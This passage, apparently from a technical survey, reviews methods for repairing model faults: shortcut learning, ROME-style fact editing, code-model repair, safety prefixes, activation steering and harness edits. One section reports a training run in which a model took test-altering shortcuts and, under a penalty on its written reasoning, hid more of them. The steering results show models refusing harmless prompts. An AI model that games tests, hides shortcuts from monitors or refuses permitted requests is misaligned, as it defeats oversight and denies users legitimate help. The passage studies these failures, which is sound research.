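| ShortcutProbe | 3.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 88.5 |
| PEEL, exact edits | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 94.1 |

Last-layer retraining did far better here than in the earlier study, where the combined gap was still 45.2 points with both cues labelled. This is probably because Alavi used balanced held-out pictures, whereas the earlier study reused a small balanced part of the training set. ShortcutProbe also narrowed all three gaps without cue labels, but it did not improve results on Spawrious, another dataset with misleading backgrounds.

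PEEL's result depends on exact edits, which are possible because UrbanCars images consist of separate layers. When an image generator made the edits, worst-group accuracy averaged 72.0% and ranged from 64.8% to 76.8%. Across the datasets where this could be checked, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits had changed the background type. Bad edits do more damage when the repair covers only some of the shortcuts. In the bird experiment, when the repair covered only the background, swapping in the wrong kind of bird in 5% of edits while keeping the original label cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%.

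These direct tests used fairly small networks, so it is less certain that the effect persists in the largest current models. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports that the best of the large vision-language models it tested scored only 37.9% on questions designed around spurious correlations. This shows that such models still had shortcuts in 2025, but it does not show that repairing one shortcut strengthens another.

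There is more direct evidence from a small language model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a Llama model with three billion weights to produce answers that a reward model scored highly. To counter the reward model's preference for long answers, they subtracted a penalty for length:

adjusted reward = reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

With λ at 4 or 8, the answers became shorter, as intended, but the model expressed more confidence and answered fewer open factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. With λ at 0, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that training pressure had moved from length to confidence. But short answers also have less room for caveats or reasoning, which could be a simpler explanation for part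 of the shift.

They also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a correction worked or moved the bias elsewhere, because the trained model produces different answers. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out a moved bias. They recommend optimising at least two models against the corrected reward, then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the answers as well as correctness.

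## Correcting facts in language models by editing weights

Language models also get facts wrong, either because they learned something false or because the world has changed since training. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, adapted the rank-one edit from image networks to change one fact at a time. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes a layer's weights with the same formula but uses a different kind of key and value for facts.

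### Turning a fact into a key and a value

Meng and colleagues first looked for the part of the network that supplies a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle", and added noise to the model's representation of the name. They then restored one internal state at a time to see which would bring back the right answer. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the last token (a word or part of a word) of the name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the feedforward layers.

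Suppose an engineer wants the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. (Researchers often test false facts like this one, because a model may already half know a true one.) ROME chooses the key and value as follows:

- The key k* is the input to the weight matrix of a middle feedforward layer at the last token of "Space Needle". The method averages it over 50 short random texts that end in the name, so that it doesn't depend on one context.
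- The value v* is an output vector that makes the model answer "Paris". Gradient descent searches for it, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a".

The snow repair used the layer's own output for a clear road as the value. ROME instead searches for a value, mainly by optimizing for one answer to one prompt. The resulting vector might represent being in Paris, or it might do little more than make the word "Paris" likely.

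The edits also work in only one direction. Changing both a sentence that starts with "The Space Needle" and one that starts with "The iconic landmark in Seattle" takes two edits, because the two subjects have different keys. Meng and colleagues present ROME as a way to study how models store knowledge, not as a practical tool for large-scale changes.

### Reliability, generality and locality

Researchers usually score an edit on three measures:

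- *Reliability* is the success rate on the edited fact itself, as when the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Paris".
- *Generality* is the success rate on other inputs that the edit should affect, usually rephrasings such as "Which city has the Space Needle?"
- Locality is the share of answers that stay the same where they should, such as the location of another landmark in Seattle.

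A locality score depends heavily on the control cases. On an existing dataset that used randomly chosen facts as controls, every method scored between 23% and 25%, about the same as the unedited model. Meng and colleagues therefore built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts. Its controls are similar subjects for which the old answer is true. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL in per cent.

| Method | Reliability | Generality (rephrased prompts) | Locality (similar subjects) |
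|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| The same, with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND, which uses a trained network | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME did well on all three measures, but the scoring was lenient. An edit counted as successful if the model gave "Paris" a higher probability than "Seattle", even if it would have answered something else.

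Rephrasing the question is also a weak test of whether an edit generalizes. A rephrased question still contains the name "Space Needle", which produces nearly the same key, and its answer is still "Paris". A model that had only learned to produce "Paris" after that name would pass. In the snow example, the equivalent test would be a second photograph of the same car.

### Facts that follow from the edit

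A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edited models get such consequences right. It used 4,000 edits built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Half the edits inserted recent true facts and half inserted false ones. Each edit came with about 19 to 27 questions on average, of six kinds. The table illustrates each kind with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The scores are the percentages of questions that GPT-2 XL answered correctly.

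| What the test checks | Example | ROME | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Prince is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe | 26.5 | 39.1 |
| Facts about the new answer | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | 37.9 | 17.0 |
| Facts that lead to the subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe | 37.7 | 13.6 |
| Other names for the subject | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling | – | – |
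| Other correct answers | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | – | – |
| Other facts about the subject | Prince's mother is the same as before | 37.6 | 34.4 |

Cohen and colleagues tested only successful edits and questions for which the model already had the necessary knowledge. Across the models and weight-editing methods they tried, average accuracy over the six kinds of question was between 38% and 66%. The edited models were much less accurate on questions that required a new inference than on questions that used another name for the subject, where accuracy was at least 86.8% in every setting.

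The last row also shows damage that CounterFact could miss. ROME had preserved most facts about similar subjects, but here it preserved only 37.6% of other facts about the same subject. This fits how ROME works, because every question about Prince produces a key close to the edited one.

Besides failing to spread, the edits often disrupted the model's answers. In a sample of 200 wrong answers that LLaMA, a model with seven billion weights, gave after ROME edits, only 20.5% were the old answer. Another 45% were non-answers such as "unknown", and the rest were other wrong answers or unrelated text.

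Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than editing the weights, scoring 29 points higher than ROME on LLaMA. The model could therefore infer many of the fact's consequences when the fact was in the prompt, but the edit apparently did not store the fact in an equally usable form. These models date from 2023 or earlier, and ROME's scores rose with model size, so the figures may not apply to current models.

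Scoring methods only on their successful edits can also make them hard to compare, because a method that rarely works can still score well. When *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested 100 of the same edits, between 18 and 99 succeeded, depending on the model and method.

### Answering without help from the evaluator

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, used editing to correct real mistakes. They collected 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets, edited each model on the questions it got wrong, and asked those questions again. Llama-2-7b-chat answered only 38.5% of the edited questions correctly, averaged over six editing methods, whereas earlier studies had reported success rates of about 96%.

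They traced the difference to four choices in how earlier studies had tested edits:

- **The prompt.** The test repeated the question from the edit, without the instructions that normally surround a question.
- **Teacher forcing.** The evaluator supplied each correct token of the answer before the model predicted the next one, so an early mistake could not spoil the rest.
- **Length.** The evaluator cut off the output at the length of the right answer.
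- **Partial credit.** The score was the share of matching tokens, so a right first name with a wrong surname still earned marks.

The next table shows how reliability changed as Yang and colleagues altered these choices one after another, using 3,000 questions and Llama-3-8b. WISE and GRACE store edits in added memory and leave the original weights unchanged. All figures are percentages.

| Evaluation | Fine-tuning | ROME | WISE | GRACE |
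|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in earlier studies | 100.0 | 98.5 | 90.8 | 99.8 |
| Instructions added to the prompt | 93.7 | 93.0 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
| No teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 59.2 | 3.6 |
| Another language model judges the answer right or wrong | 75.1 | 78.3 | 48.2 | 0.3 |
| No cut at the length of the right answer | 52.8 | 55.6 | 10.8 | 0.0 |

The last change had the largest effect on fine-tuning, ROME and WISE, because edited models often kept writing after the right answer. When asked when April Fools' Day ends, one model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Others kept repeating the right name, which is less serious than stating a wrong fact. Realistic testing also lowered average reliability on two older datasets, including CounterFact, from about 96% to 44% on one and 56% on the other, so the new questions were not the main reason for the low scores.

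All of these edits started from the original model, but a deployed model would need many corrections in succession. After 1,000 successive edits, ROME's accuracy on the edited questions was about 0.1%. Fine-tuning averaged 40.5% across three models, but the models kept only 0.4% to 20% of their answers to unrelated questions. In a smaller test of MEMIT, a version of ROME that can change many facts at once, later edits undid earlier ones and became less effective themselves.

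### Finer tests with medical images

Zhu, Wu and Shen (2026), in *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models*, applied realistic testing to models that answer questions about medical images. They ask whether a correction reaches other patients with the same finding, and whether it changes answers that were already right. Two rates keep these effects apart:

fix rate = answers that were wrong before and right after / answers that were wrong before

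flip rate = answers that were right before and wrong after / answers that were right before

Suppose a model answers six of ten related questions correctly before an edit. The edit fixes three of the four errors but breaks two of the six right answers. Accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, while the fix rate is 75% and the flip rate is 33%. Santurkar and colleagues' measure, the fraction of errors corrected, would give only the net drop in errors from four to three, or 25%.

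The benchmark has 16,276 questions about 1,398 images. The table gives results in per cent for one model, LLaVA-Med, after a single edit and after 200 successive edits. LoRA makes low-rank changes to the weights. BalancEdit stores an edited copy of one layer and uses it only for inputs whose internal representation is close enough to that of the edited case.

| Test | Measure | LoRA, 1 edit | LoRA, 200 edits | BalancEdit, 1 edit | BalancEdit, 200 edits |
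|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited question | Reliability | 100 | 96 | 100 | 60 |
| Rephrased question | Fix rate | 73 | 71 | 71 | 59 |
| Another image with the same finding | Fix rate | 98 | 95 | 82 | 63 |
| Same finding in another type of scan | Fix rate | 22 | 55 | 5 | 37 |
| Same finding alongside others | Fix rate | 63 | 68 | 31 | 23 |
| Same question, unrelated image | Flip rate | 60 | 54 | 41 | 58 |
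| Different question | Flip rate | 35 | 97 | 12 | 29 |
| Another finding in the same image | Flip rate | 71 | 65 | 71 | 53 |

After one LoRA edit, the model corrected 98% of its errors on other images with the same finding, but it also got 60% of its previously correct answers wrong when the same question came with an unrelated image. Both results would follow if the model had learned to give the new answer to that question regardless of the image. "Yes" and "no" were the most common answers in the test with unrelated images, so this shortcut would often be right by chance.

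Neither method handled combinations of findings well. For example, BalancEdit could teach a model to recognise a single brain lesion, but the model then missed that lesion when the image also contained another. Another edit corrected a diagnosis of consolidation, a sign of lung disease, on a patient's first scan. The edited model then reported consolidation on a healthy scan taken three months later, which the model had read correctly before the edit.

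The better method also depended on the number of edits. On all four medical models, LoRA had the higher overall score after one edit, but BalancEdit had the higher score after 200. On Huatuo-7B, another of these models, LoRA's reliability fell from 100% after one edit to 86% after 50, 68% after 100 and about 57% after 200.

Zhu and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to how similarly the models represent different medical concepts. The internal representations of different cases had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. When the researchers used LoRA to edit only brain and lung cases, the representations of heart and abdominal cases also shifted. BalancEdit mostly avoided this, but it depends on choosing the right distance within which an edit applies. If the distance is too small, the edit misses related cases, and if it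 is too large, unrelated edits share one edited layer.

In *ReasonEdit*, Qiu, Hou and colleagues (2026) try to make a correction apply to more related cases by asking the person who corrects an answer to explain why it was wrong. Their system stores the explanation as separate statements and adds the relevant ones to the prompt when a similar question arrives. Like the "Imagine that" prompts, this method leaves the weights unchanged.

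### Repairing models that write code

Evaluators can check a repair more strictly when the model writes code, because they can run the code. *A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents STAR, a method that finds the neurons that contributed most to a wrong token and changes their weights to favour the right one. On one dataset, STAR raised the share of CodeLlama-7B's tokens that matched the reference answers from 76.6% to 94.7%, but the researchers measured this on the same examples they used for the repairs.

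They acknowledge that such repair "cannot generalize well as intended". In one example, a model should have ended a command with "path/to/job.sh" but wrote "script/to/script.sh". After repair, it wrote "job/to/job.sh", which had the correct file name but "job" where "path" belonged.

A separate test compared the effect of each repair on other cases with the same correct token and on unrelated cases. The scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. They measure shifts in token probabilities, not the number of errors corrected.

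| Model | Method | Effect on related cases | Preservation of unrelated cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | MINT, which changes one neuron at a time | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| CodeLlama-7B | Ordinary gradient descent | 0.988 | 0.039 |
| CodeLlama-7B | STAR | 0.925 | 0.114 |
| StarCoder2-7B | STAR | 0.929 | 0.683 |
| OpenCoder-8B | STAR | 0.378 | 0.891 |

MINT left unrelated cases almost unchanged, but this is of little value because its repairs hardly affected related cases either. STAR balanced generalization and preservation better on StarCoder2-7B, but its results varied so much between models that an engineer would have to test it on each one.

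Even when an edited model's code passes its tests, the repair may not have worked. Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, edited models to use altered versions of Python functions, such as ones with the arguments in a different order. They invented the changes, so the models could not have seen them in training. They then gave the edited models five attempts at each of a set of new problems for which the unedited model had used the original function. Models edited with fine-tuning and two memory-based methods used the altered function correctly on only 13% to 19% of problems, and solved another 19% to 31% without using the function. After many successive edits, most combinations of model and method solved almost no problems, even those that involved only unaltered functions.

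Newer methods do better on single corrections. *Mind the Gaps* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ASTRA, which calculates one joint change for all the wrong tokens in an answer and fits it to four differently worded prompts. On tasks that needed a changed library function, models repaired with ASTRA wrote working programs 66.7% of the time, compared with 48.4% for STAR and 20.1% without repair. The models generated these programs without help, so the result avoids the main faults that Yang and colleagues identified. However, each test reworded the same programming task used for the repair, so it doesn't show whether the model would use the new function correctly in another program, where Chhetri and colleagues found that most edits failed.

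## Repairing unsafe and faulty behaviour in language models

Many faults in language models can't be repaired by specifying one new answer, as a factual edit does. If a model reasons badly or helps with dangerous requests, the repair has to change its behaviour across a wide range of inputs, most of which nobody has written down. The most direct repair is still to train the model on the failures that a search has found.

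*ProbeLLM* repairs a model by training it on failures from its own search, which alternates between questions on new topics and small variations on questions the model has already got wrong. GPT-5.2, a language model, writes the questions and uses web searches and Python programs to establish the right answers. The researchers mixed failures with questions the model had answered correctly. The model answered each question eight times, another language model marked the answers, and training reinforced the correct ones.

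The researchers trained two models on sets of failures of different sizes. Accuracy on difficult questions from the search rose as the training set grew to 150 or 200 examples, then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on ordinary benchmark questions stayed about the same. The researchers suggest that larger sets contain many similar failures, so the model learns narrow patterns. If so, an engineer with 500 failures may do better to train on a varied 200 than on all of them.

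Some of the improvement may not come from the repair. The difficult questions were in the test because the original model usually got them wrong, and scores selected for being low tend to rise a little on any new attempt. Because the variations are small, a test question can also closely resemble a training question. Comparison with a second model given the same amount of generic training, like the one Gao and colleagues used for images, would show how much training on the failures contributed.

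Wrong reference answers can also make correct answers look like failures, and they account for a larger share of apparent failures as models improve. Human reviewers judged about 94% of the reference answers correct. Suppose the other 6% are wrong and the model answers those questions correctly. Wrong references would then account for about 8% of the apparent failures of a model that appears to fail 80% of the questions, and about a fifth of those of GPT-5.2, which appeared to fail 29%.

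### Which reasoning failures training repaired

Training may work better on some failures than on others. Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Primitive*, tested this with 182 difficult mathematics problems. They wrote down the key idea behind each solution, such as noticing that some quantity never changes. They tested separately whether a model could find the idea from the problem alone and whether it could solve the problem once it had the idea. Like a linear probe on an image classifier, the second test shows whether the model already has an ability that it isn't using.

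Three Qwen models, with 4, 9 and 27 billion weights, failed 341 times in total. Xing and colleagues trained each model on 709 other problems, taken from examinations for doctoral students, and counted how many of the original failures it now solved. They compared three methods:

- *Fine-tuning* on proofs that people had written.
- *Self-distillation*, in which a copy of the model sees the proof and guides the model's own attempt, one token at a time.
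- *ABSORB*, their own version of self-distillation, in which the copy sees only the key idea and has limited power to overrule the model.

The table shows the percentage of failures that each method repaired.

| What the original model could do | Failures | Fine-tuning | Self-distillation | ABSORB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the key idea but not find it | 147 | 20.4 | 21.1 | 23.8 |
| Neither find nor use it | 147 | 6.8 | 8.2 | 10.2 |
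| Find it but not use it | 27 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 18.5 |
| Find it and use it, in separate tests | 20 | 35.0 | 30.0 | 45.0 |

Each method repaired two to three times as many failures when the model could already use the key idea as when it could neither find nor use it. A quick test with a hint can therefore help an engineer predict which failures training will repair. But training may not explain the whole difference. A model probably comes closer to solving a problem unaided if it can solve it with a hint, so it would also solve more of these problems by luck on a second attempt. Running the untrained models again would show how many they solve this way.

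The repair rates also leave out the problems that the models solved before training, when the three models had 205 correct answers out of a possible 546. The published percentages imply the following changes.

| Method | Failures repaired | Correct answers lost | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 50 | 62 | 193 |
| Self-distillation | 49 | 57 | 197 |
| ABSORB | 64 | 43 | 226 |

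Fine-tuning and self-distillation broke more answers than they repaired. Even ABSORB lost 21% of the answers that had been right. Its net gain of 21 answers is only just distinguishable from chance (p ≈ 0.05), and that calculation treats the three models' results as independent although all three were tested on the same problems.

ABSORB's limit on the copy seems to matter. Let s be the probability that the model gives to a possible next token, and t the probability that the copy gives to it. The token contributes

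min{s log(s/t), 0.06}

to the loss. If the model favours a token that the copy considers unlikely, say with s = 0.5 and t = 0.05, the first term is 1.15 and the cap replaces it with 0.06. The copy then exerts no further direct pressure against that token. If the copy favours a token that the model has neglected, the first term is negative and the cap has no effect. With the nine-billion-weight model, accuracy rose from 38.5% to 44.0% with the cap but fell to 31.9% without it.

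The models hardly improved at stating the key idea when asked for it directly. With ABSORB, the largest model produced two more correct solutions but found one fewer key idea. So the models did not simply learn the missing step that the diagnosis had identified.

### A small prefix in front of every prompt

Training a whole model takes time, and its owner must then distribute a new version. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, leave the model's weights unchanged and put a short trainable prefix before every prompt. A language model turns each token of its input into a vector before processing it. The prefix consists of 50 extra vectors of the same kind, which need not correspond to real words. For Llama-2-7B, the prefix contains about 200,000 numbers, or 0.003% of the model's size. Its file is less than 5 megabytes, compared with 13 gigabytes for the model,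 and the owner can remove the repair by deleting the file.

The method needs a safer model to imitate, though only its answers and not its weights. Training has two stages. The prefix first learns to make the faulty model reproduce the safer model's answers. It then learns from pairs, each with a safe answer from the safer model and an unsafe one from the faulty model. Let p be the probability that the faulty model gives to an answer without the prefix, and p′ the probability with it. The loss for a pair is

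−log σ(0.1 × [log(p′(safe)/p(safe)) − log(p′(unsafe)/p(unsafe))])

where σ turns a number into a probability. The loss falls when the prefix makes the safe answer more likely, relative to where it started, than the unsafe one. The first stage alone produced fluent text that was still toxic, and the second stage alone reduced toxicity but damaged fluency.

To measure toxicity, the researchers had models generate 25 continuations of each of a set of prompts that tend to produce insults or obscenities. The table gives the percentage of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. The instruction was an ordinary sentence asking for safe responses.

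| Model | No repair | Instruction | Prefix | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 99.2 | 83.1 | 12.5 | 46.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.3 | 89.1 | 45.8 | 35.8 |
| Aya-23-8B | 96.7 | 90.3 | 12.5 | 16.7 |

The prefix worked far better than the instruction. It also reduced toxicity on prompts from a different dataset, from 80.8% to 17.5% for Llama-3-8B. The size of the effect is uncertain because toxicity for the repaired Llama-2-7B was 18% and 43% in other experiments in the same paper.

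The test of gender bias shows how a repair can improve a score without solving the problem. One of the test's two scores is the share of generated sentences that contain a gendered word. For Vicuna-7B, a chatbot, the prefix reduced this from 31% to zero. But in two published examples, one about a friend who likes grey and the other about a friend who likes collecting, the repaired model wrote almost the same paragraph about a sociable person who enjoys travelling. A model that gave this paragraph every time would get a perfect score on this measure. The other score, which compares the probabilities of male and female words, also improved, from 0.64 to 0.26, but it wouldn't detect this problem either.

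The third test used 320 harmful requests. The three models, previously trained to be more compliant, gave unsafe answers to 68–70% of the requests without the prefix and to none with it. By the rule of thumb for tests without failures, zero out of 320 limits the true rate to about 1% on requests of this kind. But a model that refused every request, harmful or not, would also score zero.

Adding a second repair can weaken the first. In an experiment by Arif and colleagues with Llama-2-7B, the prefix for toxicity reduced the share of toxic prompts from 100% to 43%. Training the same prefix further to reduce gender bias raised the share to 58%, even though half the examples in the second round came from the first. Adding a second prefix for bias instead raised it to 83%, and averaging two separately trained prefixes returned it to 100%. An engineer who adds a repair therefore has to repeat the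 tests for all the earlier ones.

### Harmful requests and their harmless neighbours

*PatchBench* measures whether a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests also refuses harmless ones that resemble them, which the test with 320 requests did not measure. It starts from real failures, because a model that already refuses a request has nothing to repair. The researchers gave eight models 15,314 prompts from public safety tests, and a classifier called WildGuard found 6,380 answers that seemed to give harmful help. The researchers ranked these answers by harmfulness, reviewed the top 200 for each model by hand, and kept 50 per model, or 400 in total. Most of the prompts in the final set appear for only one of the eight models, so a repair set collected from one model may not work well for another.

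Each failure comes with 29 related prompts written by a language model. Nineteen make the same harmful request in another form: ten paraphrases, two translations, and seven copies with small changes to punctuation, capitals, spelling or grammar. The other ten are harmless: five keep the structure of the original request but ask about something innocent, and five use its alarming words in an innocent question. In the terms used for image classifiers, the 19 variants are fresh cases of the failure mode and the ten harmless prompts are control cases.

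The benchmark has two scores, both averaged over a model's failures:

harmful-neighbour correction = refusals among the original prompt and its 19 variants / 20

benign-neighbour preservation = prompts not refused among the 10 harmless neighbours / 10

A model that refuses everything scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second. Neither measures the quality of an answer, so a useless reply to a harmless question still counts as preserved. WildGuard, which classifies responses as refusals or non-refusals, agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 92.6% of a sample of 202 responses. It missed refusals more often than it wrongly labelled other responses as refusals.

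The researchers used the benchmark to test *activation steering*. The correction for sticking plasters in skin-cancer images removes a direction from a model's activations as it runs. These methods add one. If r is a direction associated with refusing, the repair replaces an activation vector a with

a + cr

where c sets the strength. The four methods differ mainly in how they choose c. AST uses the same strength for every prompt. CAST adds the direction only when the model's activations match a chosen pattern. AdaSteer varies the strength with a signal of how harmful the prompt seems, and AlphaSteer learns strengths under a constraint meant to protect ordinary answers.

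The table gives both scores in per cent for four of the eight models, each tested on its own 50 failures. The first number in each cell is harmful-neighbour correction and the second is benign-neighbour preservation.

| Method | Qwen 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40.1 / 98.6 | 32.2 / 99.2 | 31.2 / 97.1 | 18.2 / 98.8 |
| AlphaSteer | 92.5 / 94.2 | 73.2 / 95.8 | 87.7 / 73.8 | 65.8 / 94.8 |
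| AdaSteer | 87.9 / 84.4 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 87.6 / 86.7 |
| AST | 95.6 / 66.8 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 |
| CAST | 82.5 / 82.4 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 58.5 / 76.8 |

The models refused between 18% and 40% of the harmful prompts before any repair, although each set included a prompt that had produced a harmful answer. Some of these failures evidently depended on the exact wording. Only the increase in the refusal rate should therefore count as the repair's effect.

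Every method increased refusals of harmful prompts on every model, but also made the models refuse more harmless ones. The extreme case was AST on Gemma 4B, which raised the refusal rate from 18.2% to 87.1% on harmful prompts and from 1.2% to 71.6% on harmless ones. The gap between the two rates went from 17 to 15.5 percentage points, so the model was no better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. With AdaSteer, the same model refused harmful prompts at almost the same rate but refused only 13.3% of harmless ones, so the improvement did not require refusing so many harmless prompts.

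The researchers also tested the models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions that measures general knowledge of academic and professional subjects. MMLU scores alone would not have revealed some of the damage. The next table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Method | Qwen 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaSteer | −4.88 | −10.29 | −2.50 | −10.20 |
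| AdaSteer | −2.50 | −11.85 | −5.81 | −4.00 |
| AST | −20.81 | −21.62 | −6.20 | −17.20 |
| CAST | −3.44 | −1.16 | −0.07 | −0.52 |

CAST barely changed Llama 8B's accuracy on MMLU, which fell from 68.28% to 68.21%, but it made the model refuse many more harmless prompts that resemble harmful requests. The share of these prompts that the model answered fell from 97.1% to 70.8%. The two results probably differ because CAST acts only on prompts that match its pattern. Harmless prompts that resemble harmful requests would often match it, but few MMLU questions on subjects such as history or chemistry would.

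The reverse also happened with AdaSteer, which lowered Mistral 7B's score by only about three points on the harmless neighbours but by nearly twelve on MMLU. Neither result predicts the other, so an engineer needs to run both tests.

The harmless neighbours can also show what the repair responds to. On Llama 8B, AlphaSteer seldom made the model refuse innocent questions that contained alarming words, but often made it refuse innocent questions with the same structure as a harmful one. The model was reacting to the form of the request, a shortcut much like classifying a bird by its background. CAST had a similar problem on Llama 8B, but on Gemma 4B it reacted more to the words.

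Steering adds a direction r that represents refusal rather than the danger in a particular request, so it makes the model more likely to refuse any prompt on which the repair is active. The result depends on how well the method recognises the prompts that need the repair, and only prompts similar to the failures can test this.

### A penalty that changed what the model wrote

A repair can also hide a failure without fixing it. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and engineers read it for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of getting credit for a task without doing it as intended, such as altering a test so that faulty code passes.

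The number of shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it left out of its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who judged the training by reading the reasoning would therefore have overestimated the improvement.

A penalty of this kind can go wrong. Suppose a successful task earns 1 point, an honest attempt succeeds 40% of the time, and a shortcut always succeeds. The 1-point penalty applies only if the reasoning mentions the shortcut.

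| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Shortcut, mentioned in the reasoning | 0 |
| Honest attempt | 0.4 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 |

Training favours behaviour with a higher reward, so it discourages the behaviour in the first row but encourages that in the third more than that in the second. A larger penalty would not help, because it would lower only the first row's reward. The penalty has to depend on whether the model took the shortcut, which someone must determine from its actions, for example by checking which files it changed.

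This repair is worse than an ordinary instance patch because it makes the remaining failures harder to detect, whereas a failed repair of a snow classifier leaves the errors as easy to find as before. Google gives it as an example of why the company does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The same caution applies to any repair whose training signal is also the test of success. An engineer who trains against a detector should judge the result using evidence that played no part in the training.

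### Editing the software around the model

Some failures can be repaired without changing the model. An *agent* is a language model that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as searching a shop's website and buying a product. Ordinary software, called a harness, gives the model its instructions, passes its actions to the website and returns the results. *Harness-R1* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a second language model, the "engineer", to read records of an agent's failures and write changes to the harness.

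The changes can take effect when a task starts, before the model chooses an action, before that action runs, or after the result comes back. For instance, the software could rewrite a command that the website would reject, or step in when the agent keeps repeating an action that isn't working.

Shao and colleagues first trained the engineer on about 1,000 examples of successful edits from GPT-5.5. They then trained it by trial and error on about 1,500 sets of failures. For each set, the engineer wrote eight alternative edits, and the agent repeated the tasks with each one. The reward for an edit was the average improvement over a batch of n tasks:

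(1/n) Σᵢ (result of task i with the edit − result of task i without it)

The batch included tasks that the agent had already completed, which served as controls during training, so an edit that fixed three tasks and broke two earned little reward. The reward depended on task outcomes, not on how convincing the edit looked.

The researchers tested the engineer in three settings: shopping on a simulated website, household tasks in a text-based world, and questions about databases. With edits based on its failures, an agent using the nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model completed 53.6% of tasks on average, up from 44.3%. But those failures came from the same tasks, so the result partly measures performance on the tasks used to make the repairs.

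A second experiment is better evidence. In each setting, the engineer saw only ten failures and wrote one edit, which the researchers tested on all the other tasks, 1,270 in total. They repeated this with three different selections of failures. The success rate rose every time, by 8.9 points on average. When two much larger models without this training, Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote the edits, the success rate fell by 4.3 and 0.4 points respectively. Ten failures can therefore be enough to write a repair that works on many other tasks, but the gain depended on the engineer's training.

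The new tasks came from the same three settings as the engineer's training, so they are fresh cases from the same source, one of the levels of testing described earlier. The engineer had already had many chances to learn which edits help in those settings. The experiment doesn't show what the engineer could do with ten failures from an unfamiliar website. It did work with unfamiliar models. When the engineer wrote new edits for agents based on 20 other model configurations, average success rose for every one, by 7 points overall.

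Most of the benefit came from changes at two of the four stages. Disabling the changes that took effect just before an action lowered the success rate by 3.9 points, and disabling those that followed a result lowered it by 3.3. The other two stages accounted for less than one point each. Much of the repair therefore seems to consist of catching bad actions and recovering from them. The model would presumably make the same mistakes if connected to different software.

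Training the agent itself helped more. Fine-tuning the Qwen3.5 model raised its average success from 44.3% to 59.2%, and a new engineer trained for the improved agent raised it to 64.2%. The two repairs address partly different failures, so an engineer can use both.

The averages don't show that the edits made the agent worse at some tasks. In the household tasks, edits to the software raised the original agent's success rate from 16.9% to 58.4% when it had to clean an object and put it away, but lowered it from 47.5% to 39.3% when the task involved two objects. The reward was an average over all tasks in a batch, so an edit could earn a high score while making the agent worse at one kind of task.

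## Choosing a repair and searching again afterwards

The choice of repair is usually limited, because each one needs something the engineer may lack, such as group labels or a way to edit the cue. The table lists a suggested first repair for each situation. If several rows apply, it makes sense to start with the easiest repair that fits the diagnosed cause. Retraining the last layer takes minutes and also tests whether the network has the features it needs.

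| What the engineer has | What to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A held-out set, balanced across labelled groups | Retraining the last layer | The set is too small, or the new layer still uses the shortcut |
| Group labels for the training set | Subsampling, or group DRO if subsampling would discard too much | The network relies more on a shortcut that nobody labelled |
| A cue that people or software can edit | Counterfactual pairs | Poor or narrow edits teach a new shortcut |
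| A budget for new data | New examples of the failure mode, mixed with control cases | Wrong labels, and damage to tasks missing from the mixture |
| Access to the weights, but few examples | Rule editing, or removing the cue's direction from the activations | Damage to inputs that resemble the failure mode |
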